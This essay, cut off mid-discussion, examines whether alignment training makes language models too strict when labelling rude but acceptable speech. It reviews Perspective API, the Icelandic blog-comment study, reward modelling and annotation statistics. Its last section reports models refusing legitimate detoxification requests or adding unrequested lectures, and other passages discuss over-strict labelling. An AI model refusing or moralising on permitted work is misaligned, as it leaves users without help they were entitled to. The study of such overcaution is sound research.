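# Does alignment training make language models too strict about informal and private toxic speech?

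## Toxic speech, social acceptability and models as labellers

Websites increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for content moderation, which means deciding which posts and comments to keep, hide or remove. The models read a comment and return a label such as "toxic", "hateful" or "acceptable". Researchers also use these labels to measure how hostile a forum or comment section is. People's judgements depend on who is talking to whom, and many people accept a rude remark between friends that they would object to from a stranger. Some researchers suspect that models fail to make this allowance because of alignment training, the stage of development that steers a model towards helpful and harmless replies. The claim grew out of a study of Icelandic blog comments. Testing it requires care about what the labels mean, because a model can seem too strict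 simply by answering a different question from the one people had in mind.

### Toxic, hateful, unacceptable

The best-known definition of toxic speech, from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion". Hate speech is narrower, covering threats, defamation or denigration aimed at people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Platform rules are similar. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, prohibits direct attacks on people over protected characteristics but treats attacks on ideas or institutions differently, as Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) note in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*. Social acceptability is a separate concept. It refers to whether people judge that someone may properly make a remark in a given setting, meaning who is speaking to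 whom and where.

Suppose someone writes, "You absolute donkey, you've booked the wrong weekend again." A labeller who sees only this sentence has good grounds to mark it toxic, because it is rude and disrespectful. It isn't hate speech, because it targets no protected characteristic. Between two old friends it is acceptable and probably affectionate, but most people would object if a teacher wrote it to a pupil.

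The second half of Jigsaw's definition complicates this a little, because the friend is not going to leave the discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, whereas Jigsaw's instructions to the people who labelled its training data accepted either one. Under those instructions, the donkey remark is toxic simply because it is rude. It is also doubtful that toxicity makes people leave. The paper cites an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

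Berezin and colleagues propose including the setting in the definition of toxicity. They score an event made up of the words, the context and a particular audience. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the audience's reaction: ν is how far the audience thinks the words break the relevant norms, and σ is how much stress the words cause it. Toxicity is a function g(ν, σ) that never falls when either input rises and equals zero when either input is zero. The simplest choice is the product. With invented numbers, the donkey remark might score 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for the old friend and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for a stranger. For a group, they suggest a weighted average. If nine friends and one newcomer read the remark and all count equally, it scores 0.044; if the newcomer alone carries half the weight, it scores 0.18. The group score therefore depends a good deal on how much each person's reaction counts,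 which is a policy choice.

This proposal captures something real about how insults work, but no measurements support it, and it requires information that moderators seldom have. It also implies that a hostile message in a language the recipient can't read has low toxicity, a result accepted in the paper. Most existing datasets and tools score only the wording, so it is clearer to use "toxic" for the wording and "acceptable" for people's judgement of it in a given setting.

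### From Perspective to prompted models

For most of the past decade, automated labelling was done with classifiers, programs that learn from many thousands of comments labelled by people and then score new ones. The dominant classifier was Perspective API, a service that other programs can call, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 after collaborating with Wikimedia. It was free, covered 18 languages and returned a score in about a tenth of a second. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Developers of language models also used it to filter toxic text out of training data and to grade the finished models' output.

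Perspective took a short text with no information about speaker, target or conversation, and returned a score between 0 and 1. The donkey remark would therefore get the same score in every setting. The score was hard to interpret, since 0.8 did not mean that 80% of readers would find a comment toxic. In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and later researchers found that the tool disproportionately flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs. It also underrated some abuse, giving one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers, and when outside researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Perspective was a classifier and never went through the alignment training that chatbots get, so false alarms on harmless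 speech were a problem before people suspected aligned models of being too strict.

Jigsaw is shutting down the Perspective API on December 31, 2026, and will not directly help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its stated reasons are that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Many users will presumably switch to language models. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, someone replying on behalf of Discourse, which makes forum software, told Perspective users that the company's AI plugin already gave its customers a more flexible replacement.

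A language model can label comments without any training specific to the task. The user sends it a prompt with four parts:

- a definition, such as Jigsaw's sentence about rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language
- an instruction, such as "decide whether the comment below is toxic"
- the text of the comment
- an answer scale, such as yes or no, or a rating from 1 to 5

The wording of the question, the answer scale and the way a program records the model's answer can all affect the result. Asking whether a comment is toxic is a different task from asking whether a friend would mind it, and researchers must choose a cut-off on a five-point scale before they can count errors. The model also has no information about the setting unless the prompt states it or the comment reveals it.

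Using a platform's whole rulebook as the definition is called "policy-as-prompt". *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) explains that a platform that changes its rules can edit the prompt instead of gathering new labels and retraining a classifier. Some models are built only for this job, including gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to supply the model with one's own categories, definitions and thresholds. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it to developers who lack enough examples to train a good classifier and who care more about explainable labels than about speed. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. More fundamentally, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026)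 argues that moderation depends on context, time and intention, and so needs deliberation and appeals as well as rules.

The largest platforms are shifting moderation from people to AI anyway. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would roll out more advanced AI enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was about 80 languages. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirms that the tools run on large language models. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that these models had replaced half of all human review requests by the summer, and that Meta planned for them to handle 90% for some types of content by the end of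 the year.

In Meta's tests, its systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees told the *Guardian* the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Both accounts provide little evidence about rude but acceptable speech, because the company's figures average many kinds of violation and the employees gave impressions without counts.

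### How alignment training works

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The result is a base model. It continues text, and it may respond to a labelling prompt by adding another comment in the same style. Alignment training turns it into something that answers, typically in this order:

1. **Example answers.** People, or another model, write good replies to a range of prompts, and the developer trains the base model to produce replies like them.
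2. **Preference comparisons.** The model writes two or more replies to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one under guidelines about helpfulness and harm. The rater may be a person or another model working from written principles.
3. **Optimisation.** The developer adjusts the model so that it produces more of the kind of reply that raters prefer.

A common way to do the last step is to train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score r. The developer fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). That probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A scores 2 points higher. The developer then adjusts the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty, which is a constant β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. Without the penalty, the model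 tends to find odd replies that score well but read badly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons.

Most of these comparisons concern the model's own replies, such as whether it should write an insult when a user asks for one. Labelling an insult that somebody else wrote is a different task. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) observes that the raters' preferences also come mostly from a few languages with plentiful data. Comparing a model before and after alignment is difficult in practice because the training that might shift its standards also teaches it to answer labelling prompts reliably.

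### Measuring disagreement

Researchers score a model by comparing its labels with reference labels, which are usually the majority vote of several people. The false alarm rate is the share of texts with the reference label "harmless" that the model labels "harmful". The miss rate is the share of texts with the reference label "harmful" that the model labels "harmless". An over-strict model has a high false alarm rate, often with a low miss rate.

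Many studies report only overall agreement, which can mislead badly when one label is rare. Take 100 invented comments, of which people consider four toxic:

| | Reference label: toxic | Reference label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model label: toxic** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Model label: harmless** | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| **Total** | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The model and the reference agree on 2 + 88 = 90 comments, or 90%, but a program that labels every comment harmless would agree with the reference on 96%. The model's false alarm rate is 8/96, about 8%, and its miss rate is 2/4, or 50%. Of the ten comments it flags, the reference labels eight harmless.

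Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. Here the chance of both choosing "toxic" is 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004, and the chance of both choosing "harmless" is 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.864, which makes 0.868 in total. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was achievable:

κ = (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) ≈ 0.24

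A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The program that labels everything harmless scores 0. If the model and the reference each labelled half the comments toxic, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

A low kappa alone is not evidence that a model is too strict, because kappa doesn't depend on which labeller is stricter. If we swapped the two labellers in the table, people would consider ten comments toxic and the model would flag four. Kappa would still be 0.24, but the model would be too lenient, with a false alarm rate of about 2% and a miss rate of 80%.

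### The labeller's own view or a written rule

All of these measures take the reference label as given, but its meaning depends on what the labellers were asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In own-view labelling ("descriptive" in the paper), labellers are asked what they themselves think, as in a survey. In rule-based labelling ("prescriptive"), they are asked to set their opinions aside and apply a written standard.

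In an experiment to show how much this matters, 60 people in three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. The experiment measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two labellers.

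| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines brought people's labels close to agreement, but a short definition did not. The people who got only the definition seem to have relied on their own opinions. This was one small experiment on one set of posts, and high agreement shows only that people applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines were good. The result is still directly relevant to models, because many labelling prompts contain only a sentence or two of definition, which leaves most of the judgement to the labeller.

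Large platforms mostly want rule-based labels. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its experts write the policies and that, before deploying an AI system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Under this approach, a model is too strict if it flags comments that the rules allow, and disagreement among reviewers is a sign that someone has misread the rules or that the rules are unclear.

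When people label comments by their own view of what is acceptable, they may genuinely disagree, and a majority vote hides this. If 11 of 20 people find a comment acceptable, the reference label is "acceptable", and a model that labels it unacceptable, as the other nine did, is counted as wrong. Calling a model too strict then means that it rejects comments more often than a particular group of people does, so the choice of group matters.

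A study that mixes toxicity with social acceptability can misjudge a model. A model that is given Jigsaw's definition and labels the donkey remark toxic has applied the definition, arguably well. But if the reference labels come from people who said whether they would accept the remark from a friend, the study counts the model's answer as a false alarm, even though the model was never asked that question.

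## The Icelandic study behind the claim

The suspicion that alignment training makes models too strict about speech between friends appears in a short passage near the end of *Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025), a paper about building a dataset of Icelandic blog comments. The comments are labelled for toxicity, hate speech, emotions and sarcasm, among other things, to support content moderation in Icelandic, which has few such resources. Two of the three researchers had worked on an earlier Icelandic dataset that sampled comments at random. It contained few examples of rare behaviour such as hate speech, and people often disagreed about the labels. This time a language model labelled the comments first, and people checked a selection of its labels. The remark about alignment comes in a discussion of why the model and the people sometimes disagreed.

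### A model first, then people

The comments come from one of Iceland's oldest blogging platforms still in use. Its writers are probably mostly men, since 7,539 of the 24,193 author names end in "-son" and 2,374 end in "-dóttir", although most names have neither ending.

GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2024, labelled about 800,000 comments. For each one it received the beginning of the blog post, the earlier comments in the thread and an instruction beginning "You are an expert at analyzing Icelandic blog comments." It then filled in a form covering 25 tasks at once. In most tasks it gave a rating from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) for whether the comment had some property. Six tasks concerned the social acceptability of making the comment:

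- to strangers
- to acquaintances
- to close friends
- as a teacher, to young children
- as a teacher, to teenagers
- in a parliamentary speech

For each task, the researchers then picked 1,200 candidate comments for people to check: 600 that the model had rated 5, 500 that it had rated 1, and a random sample of 100 shared by all 25 tasks. The annotators answered yes or no, one task at a time, and could read the blog post and the earlier comments. The Icelandic instructions emphasised that their personal judgement was crucial and that there were no strictly right or wrong answers. This is own-view labelling in the sense of Röttger and colleagues, so the reference labels record what these particular people thought.

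The 170 labellers were volunteers with an average age of about 38, and roughly two thirds had a university degree. The researchers recruited most of them through Facebook groups, with advertisements about the benefits of training models to detect hate speech and toxic behaviour. People who volunteer for that cause may well be less tolerant of rude comments than the average Icelander. If so, the study would understate how much stricter the model is than the Icelandic public.

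### Agreement in the six settings

The volunteers labelled only part of the material, between 381 and 526 comments for each acceptability question. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues measured the model's agreement with the majority vote of the human labellers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They measured agreement between people using Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance but allows the number of labellers to vary from comment to comment.

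| Setting | Comments with a human label | With two or more human labels | Agreement among people (alpha) | Model and people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintances | 395 | 44 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Teaching young children | 448 | 68 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Strangers | 526 | 129 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Teaching teenagers | 390 | 51 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Close friends | 381 | 33 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Parliamentary speech | 404 | 58 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

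The model agreed with people much less about close friends than about strangers or acquaintances, and parliament was the next worst. People also agreed least with each other in these two settings, and a model cannot match a group of people who disagree among themselves. The pattern therefore may not support the alignment explanation, which names exactly these two settings. In four of the six settings, including parliament, the model's kappa is higher than the people's alpha. For close friends it is lower, but only by 0.08. According to the paper, tasks with low agreement among people usually have low agreement with the model too, and some things, such as sarcasm and trolling, are hard to detect in text.

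The alpha for close friends is also very imprecise because it comes from only 33 comments, nearly all with two labels. If "yes" and "no" were about equally common, an alpha of 0.44 means the two labels differed on about nine of the 33 comments. Two fewer disagreements would have raised it to about 0.58, the figure for teenagers.

The kappa of 0.36 is based on far more comments, so the gap between it and the 0.76 for strangers is unlikely to be due to chance. But only one person labelled each of 348 of the 381 comments about close friends, so the "majority vote" for those comments was one person's opinion. For toxicity, 585 of 981 comments had at least two labels.

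(Some figures in the paper's text don't match its table. Human agreement on sympathy, for example, is 0.83 in the text and 0.53 in the table. The mismatches on acceptability are trivial, and all the figures here are from the table.)

### Which way the disagreements ran

To test the claim about strictness, we need to know how often the model rejected comments that people accepted, and how often it accepted comments that people rejected. The paper doesn't report these figures, and kappa would be the same if they were swapped. The public release doesn't settle the matter either, because the dataset record (Einarsson, Friðriksdóttir and Arnardóttir, 2024) lists fields for the labeller, the task, the labeller's answer, the comment and its context, but none for the model's rating.

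It is possible to make an educated guess. Let a be the share of the model's rejections that people accept, and b the share of the model's acceptances that people reject. If the model rejected half of the comments in the sample, chance agreement is 50% whatever people answer, and kappa simplifies to:

κ = 1 − (a + b)

The planned samples were close to an even split, with 500 comments the model rated 1 and 600 it rated 5. So a and b should add up to roughly 0.64 for close friends, 0.24 for strangers and 0.49 for parliament.

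One way to reach 0.64 is for people to accept 60% of the comments that the model considered unfit for a close friend and reject 4% of those it considered fine. Accepting 4% and rejecting 60% would give the same kappa, but it seems unlikely that people objected to most of the comments that the model was confident one could make to a close friend. The model was therefore probably stricter than people in this setting. This is a guess from the study's plan, though. Volunteers labelled fewer than a third of the candidates for this question, and the comments they labelled may not have had the planned split. People's low agreement with each other also suggests that some understood the question differently, which would produce errors in both directions.

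### How the paper words its explanation

In their discussion, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues write that models reflect the values of their creators, citing Tao and colleagues as showing that GPT-4o mini mostly mirrors the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They expect this to reduce agreement on questions that depend on culture. As an example, they write that ethical alignment during training "may influence the model's ability to judge appropriateness in social contexts". They suggest that a model "might consistently classify toxic or hateful comments as unacceptable" in contexts where people would sometimes let them pass, such as "private conversations among friends or informal parliamentary discourse".

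This is a conjecture, worded with "may" and "might", and the study does not test it. The passage also combines two explanations, either of which could be true without the other. A model might have absorbed foreign norms from its pretraining text, in which case its base model would have them too, or alignment training might have made it stricter than the text it learned from. The cultural explanation fits Iceland somewhat poorly, since Iceland is itself a Protestant European country. The volunteers also judged whether a comment would be appropriate in a parliamentary speech, a more formal setting than the "informal parliamentary discourse" in the explanation.

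### The model rejected few comments between friends

The model's ratings of all 800,000 comments are harder to reconcile with the conjecture. For close friends, acquaintances and strangers, and for teaching teenagers, the ratings lean heavily towards "acceptable", with few comments rated unacceptable. For parliamentary speeches and for teaching young children, a substantial number of comments fall at every point of the scale.

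The toxicity ratings are also spread out, so the model rated a substantial number of comments as clearly toxic but few as unfit to say to a friend, or even to a stranger. It must therefore have rated many comments as toxic but not as unacceptable in those settings. The strength of this inference depends on how few comments it rated as unfit, but the ratings are hard to reconcile with a model that consistently treats toxic comments as unacceptable. The model also clearly rated comments somewhat differently depending on the setting.

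The model rejected many comments for parliament and for young children, but not necessarily because they were rude. The acceptability questions cover topic and formality as well as insult. A polite comment about mortgage rates would be strange to say to a class of six-year-olds, and a one-line joke may be out of place in a parliamentary speech. A rejection therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is strict about toxic speech.

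A narrower version of the conjecture could still be true. The model may reject few comments between friends but be wrong about most of those it does reject, which would be consistent with both the low kappa and the lenient overall ratings.

### What the selected comments can show

The researchers selected comments by the model's own rating. The human labels can therefore show how often people agree with a given rating, but estimating the false alarm rate over all comments takes a further step. Some invented numbers for the close-friends question illustrate the difference.

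Suppose that the model rejects 16,000 of the 800,000 comments, or 2%, and accepts the rest (ignoring the middle ratings for now). People check 500 of the rejected comments and 600 of the accepted ones. They accept 64% of the first group and 99% of the second. If those shares hold for all the comments, the counts are:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Checked sample: model rejects** | 320 | 180 |
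| **Checked sample: model accepts** | 594 | 6 |
| **All comments: model rejects** | 10,240 | 5,760 |
| **All comments: model accepts** | 776,160 | 7,840 |

Kappa in this sample is 0.37, almost the same as in the real study. The false alarm rate in the sample is 320/914, or 35%, and the miss rate is 6/186, or 3%, which makes the model look very strict. Across all comments, the false alarm rate is 10,240/786,400, or 1.3%, and the miss rate is 7,840/13,600, or 58%. People gave the same answers in both cases, but the sample rates are misleading because comments that the model rejects make up 45% of the sample and only 2% of all comments.

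The sample directly shows that people would accept 64% of what the model rejects. Calculating the false alarm rate requires reweighting, which means multiplying the shares in each group by that group's size among all comments, as in the lower half of the table. The result depends heavily on those sizes. If the model rejected 20% of comments, as it conceivably did for parliament, the same answers from people would imply a false alarm rate of about 14%.

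Reweighting the real data would also require human labels for the comments that the model rated 2, 3 or 4, and the volunteers could have seen those only among the 100 random comments. In principle, the random comments alone give an unbiased estimate of the false alarm rate, but if the model rejects 2% of comments for close friends, it would reject only about two of the 100.

Leaving out the middle ratings probably raises agreement, since people agree more on clear cases. It also removes the borderline remarks, which are presumably the ones where it matters most whether the listener is a friend. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend that later work target borderline cases.

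### Other limits of the design

For the question of alignment, the most serious gap is that the study had no base model for comparison. Every rating came from one model that had already been through alignment training, so even a perfect count of its errors would not show whether that training caused them or the model had the same standards beforehand.

The six settings also had mostly different comments. To keep the dataset varied, the researchers excluded comments they had selected for one task from the selection for the others, so only the 100 random comments could appear under more than one question. The claim is about remarks that people call toxic but would accept from a friend. Finding such remarks requires human labels for both toxicity and acceptability on the same comment, which at most 100 comments in the dataset can have. Because the comments differed between settings, the low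 kappa for close friends may also partly reflect which comments the researchers drew for that question.

The task also differed somewhat between people and the model. The people considered one question about a comment, while the model gave all 25 answers in a single reply, where earlier answers can influence later ones. If the form listed the tasks in the same order as the paper, the model rated a comment's toxicity and hatefulness before its acceptability. That could pull the acceptability ratings towards the toxicity ratings even if alignment had no effect.

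The sympathy task shows that wording alone can cause disagreement. The model's kappa on this task was only 0.25, and the paper suggests that the volunteers took the Icelandic word "samúð" in a narrow sense, because Icelanders tend to use it for condolences after a death. A volunteer and a model could also differ over what "appropriate" covers.

The labelling website let volunteers compare their answers with GPT-4o mini's predictions as they worked. The instructions told them to rely on their own judgement, but anyone who used the feature may have drifted towards the model's standards, which would hide disagreement and raise kappa.

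### Later use of the dataset

GPT-4o mini was a budget model in 2024, so its results are weak evidence about the models that platforms use now. Newer models have been tested on part of the dataset, but for sentiment (whether a comment is positive, negative or neutral). Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, report that EuroEval, a public leaderboard that compares language models in European languages, uses the sentiment labels as one of its official Icelandic tests. They point out that the dataset was not designed as a benchmark. They left it out of their own check of Icelandic benchmarks for faulty examples because some of them had helped create it and they wanted to be impartial.

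A researcher could run a similar exercise with the acceptability labels by putting the same six questions to a current model, or to a base model and its aligned version, and counting the errors in each direction. The questions have about 2,500 human-labelled entries between them, and the release includes a script that fetches the comments and blog posts.

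## The view that alignment training makes models too strict

The Icelandic researchers suggested this explanation only in passing, but a much fuller case can be made for it. There is good evidence that alignment training makes models avoid writing rude language. That avoidance would explain over-strict labels only if it also affected how models judge other people's writing, and the evidence for this is weaker.

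### How a preference for politeness grows

Suppose a user asks a model for a birthday message to an old friend. One draft begins "Happy birthday, you absolute donkey" and the other is warm and polite. A rater comparing the drafts follows guidelines about harm and doesn't know whether the friends insult each other for fun. Most raters would probably pick the polite draft.

Say they pick it 82% of the time. The reward model will then score the polite draft about 1.5 points higher, because 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.82. If the optimisation step then found the best possible trade-off between high scores and the penalty on drift, the result would be:

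log-odds of A over B after training = log-odds before + (r_A − r_B) / β

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so even odds give 0. Here r is a reply's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If a model was originally equally likely to write either draft, training with β = 1 makes it write the polite one 82% of the time, as often as the raters preferred it. With β = 0.5, that rises to 95%. Real training only approximates this formula, but it shows how a moderate preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the model.

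A reward model must also score replies that no rater has seen, so it may learn a general penalty on certain words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined how reward models score single words as answers to a prompt about the greatest thing ever. One model gave its lowest scores to words for harm and suffering, slurs and profanities. Some names of identity groups also scored badly, probably because they appear so often in rejected replies. A swear word is a poor answer to that prompt anyway, so its low score is not surprising. The penalty is also not universal, since another model from the same developer gave its lowest scores to very different words.

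Reward models can also penalize a dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that some of them reversed their preference between two replies when researchers rewrote the same text in African American Language, which is rare in the preference data.

Studies differ on whether alignment training makes models write less toxic text. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tended to answer offensive prompts with offensive text, and that their aligned versions did so substantially less. But *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found no significant change in toxicity across the training stages, even though the rejected reply in its data was usually more toxic than the preferred one. The paper attributes this to the preferred replies also containing toxic text.

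### From not writing an insult to not accepting one

The formula applies to labels too, because a label is a reply. When a prompt asks whether a remark to a friend is acceptable, the model replies "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Training makes these labels stricter if the reward model scores "unacceptable" higher than accuracy justifies.

Alignment training could make models too strict in several ways. Raters may prefer cautious answers when users ask a chatbot whether it is OK to call a friend an idiot. A reward model could give a lower score to "acceptable" when it follows an insult, because the combination resembles an endorsement. Training could also change internal features that the model uses both to write and to judge text, which could make it stricter even if raters never compared two labels.

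But raters also reward accuracy. Someone who compares two labels for a harmless remark should choose the correct one, and the prompt doesn't ask the model to write anything rude. Developers who sell models for moderation also have an obvious reason to train for accurate labels. Training a model to avoid writing rude text could therefore plausibly make it too strict when judging such text, but this effect is far from guaranteed.

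### A uniform shift or a loss of sensitivity to setting

"Too strict" could describe two changes. One is a uniform shift, in which training adds the same amount to the log-odds of "unacceptable" for every remark in every setting. Adding 1.5, for example, raises a probability of 0.40 to about 0.75. The other is a loss of sensitivity, in which the model's judgments no longer depend on who is speaking to whom. The figures below are invented probabilities of "unacceptable", and the last column assumes that the model judges every remark as if it were said to a stranger.

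| Remark and setting | Before training | Uniform shift of 1.5 | Loss of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You absolute donkey", to an old friend | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| "That was a silly question", teacher to pupil | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| "You absolute donkey", to a stranger | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

A uniform shift keeps the three remarks in the same order. If the original cut-off for "unacceptable" was 0.50, raising it to 0.82 restores every original label. No cut-off can restore the original labels in the last column, because the friendly insult now ranks above the teacher's put-down. The model has also become more lenient about the put-down, so a model can lose sensitivity without becoming stricter on average.

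A very large shift and a loss of sensitivity can be hard to tell apart from yes-or-no labels. Adding 5 to the log-odds would raise the donkey remark's probability of being judged unacceptable to 0.94 for the friend and above 0.99 for the stranger. The model would answer "unacceptable" both times and appear to ignore the setting, although its probabilities would still reflect it. The Icelandic conjecture, that models consistently reject toxic comments that people sometimes let pass, would fit either one.

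Aligned models probably have not lost all sensitivity to setting. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) used 555 Americans' ratings, from 0 to 9, of 37 behaviours in each of 15 situations, and found that models predicted these norms better than individual people did. However, predicting what Americans think about everyday behaviour is easier than labelling an insult, and a model could predict a norm correctly without applying it in its own judgements.

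Models capture differences between countries less well. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated behaviours in various situations. Models that underestimate variation will be too strict for some societies and too lenient for others, though alignment training isn't necessarily the cause.

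A model can also respond to changes in context as people do even if its average judgement differs from theirs. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared models with people on basic moral scenarios and on versions with one detail changed. Agreement on the basic scenarios was largely unrelated to whether a model responded to the changes as people did. One model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, agreed with people on only 35% of the basic scenarios but tracked their responses to the changes well. People's judgements also moved more when the relationship changed than when the consequences did (0.122 against 0.083 on the paper's index), which suggests that varying the relationship is a good way to test for lost sensitivity.

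### Ethical judgement and cultural norms inside models

*The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for a link between ethics training and cultural errors. It examines the internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes a text) of six base models and their aligned versions.

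The researchers took several thousand short descriptions of actions that English-speaking people had marked as right or wrong. For each model, they fitted a line separating the activations for right actions from those for wrong ones, which gave a direction in the model's internal space from "wrong" to "right". They then gave the models 1,818 stories about etiquette in 75 countries and asked whether the behaviour was socially acceptable. In one story, a guest presents flowers with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon.

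For each acceptable behaviour, the researchers measured how far the model's activations pointed towards "right" along its ethical direction and how strongly the model favoured "no" over "yes". A negative correlation means that the model tends to reject acceptable behaviours when its activations for them point towards "wrong".

| Model | Base version | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | −0.295 | −0.286 |
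| LLaMA-2 13B | −0.302 | −0.545 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | −0.397 | −0.635 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.498 | −0.696 |
| Gemma-2 2B | −0.095 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.045 | −0.274 |

The correlation is clearly stronger after alignment in four of the six pairs. For LLaMA-2 13B, the ethical direction accounts for about 9% of the variation in the base model's tendency to reject and 30% in the aligned model's. A second test used 1,227 multiple-choice questions about customs. When the aligned LLaMA-2 13B chose a wrong answer, that answer tended to lie closer to "right" than the correct one did, a pattern the base model did not show.

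Ramezani and Xu also added a multiple of the ethical direction to the activations of the aligned LLaMA-2 13B. The model then rejected fewer acceptable customs and approved more unacceptable ones, and its overall score improved. So the direction influences the model's answers, but the rise in wrong approvals suggests that the intervention worked partly by making the model more likely to approve any custom.

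These results fit the idea that alignment makes models apply ethical judgement to questions of custom, but there are reasons for caution. Base models often answer yes-or-no questions erratically, and this noise would weaken their correlations even if ethics influenced base and aligned models equally. The correlations also show only that aligned models' rejections follow the ethical direction more closely, not that these models reject a larger number of acceptable customs. The stories concern etiquette rather than insults, and they leave out the country, so a model has to infer whose norms apply. Ramezani and Xu leave the origin of the pattern open and name gaps in pretraining data as one possible cause.

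They also found that, in the models, the norms of North America, Europe and Central Asia were closest to "right" and those of South Asia, Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa were furthest from it. If this mechanism is why models are too strict, it should affect Iceland less than most countries.

### Softening, refusing and judging

Aligned models are also cautious when they rewrite offensive text. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, the model that labelled the Icelandic comments, to paraphrase 23,347 English sentences containing slurs, slang and other expressions, with no instruction about tone. The model produced three paraphrases of each sentence and refused outright in only 232 of 70,041 cases.

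Ten linguists then sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases into four levels (polite, informal, derogatory and taboo) without being told which were paraphrases. Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences and 37.9% of the derogatory ones kept their level when paraphrased, compared with 87.1% of the polite ones. On average, taboo sentences dropped by 1.7 levels and derogatory ones by 0.87. The paper attributes this softening to alignment, but it didn't test a base model. The task may also be partly responsible, because a paraphrase needs different words and a slur may have few equally offensive synonyms.

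Ferrara and colleagues separately asked six smaller open models to assign the same four levels. The models matched the linguists on only 35% to 52% of sentences. Gemma 2 and Ministral tended to label the paraphrases polite whatever the original was, and Llama 3.1 labeled none of them taboo, so overuse of the taboo label doesn't explain the disagreement. GPT-4o mini was not one of the six, so the study can't show whether a model that softens more also judges more strictly.

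Outright refusal is more common when the prompt draws attention to the toxicity. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to detoxify offensive English texts while keeping their meaning. This is a legitimate request, but the models refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. These figures include replies that rewrote the text but added a lecture. Another language model counted the refusals, and people checked a sample.

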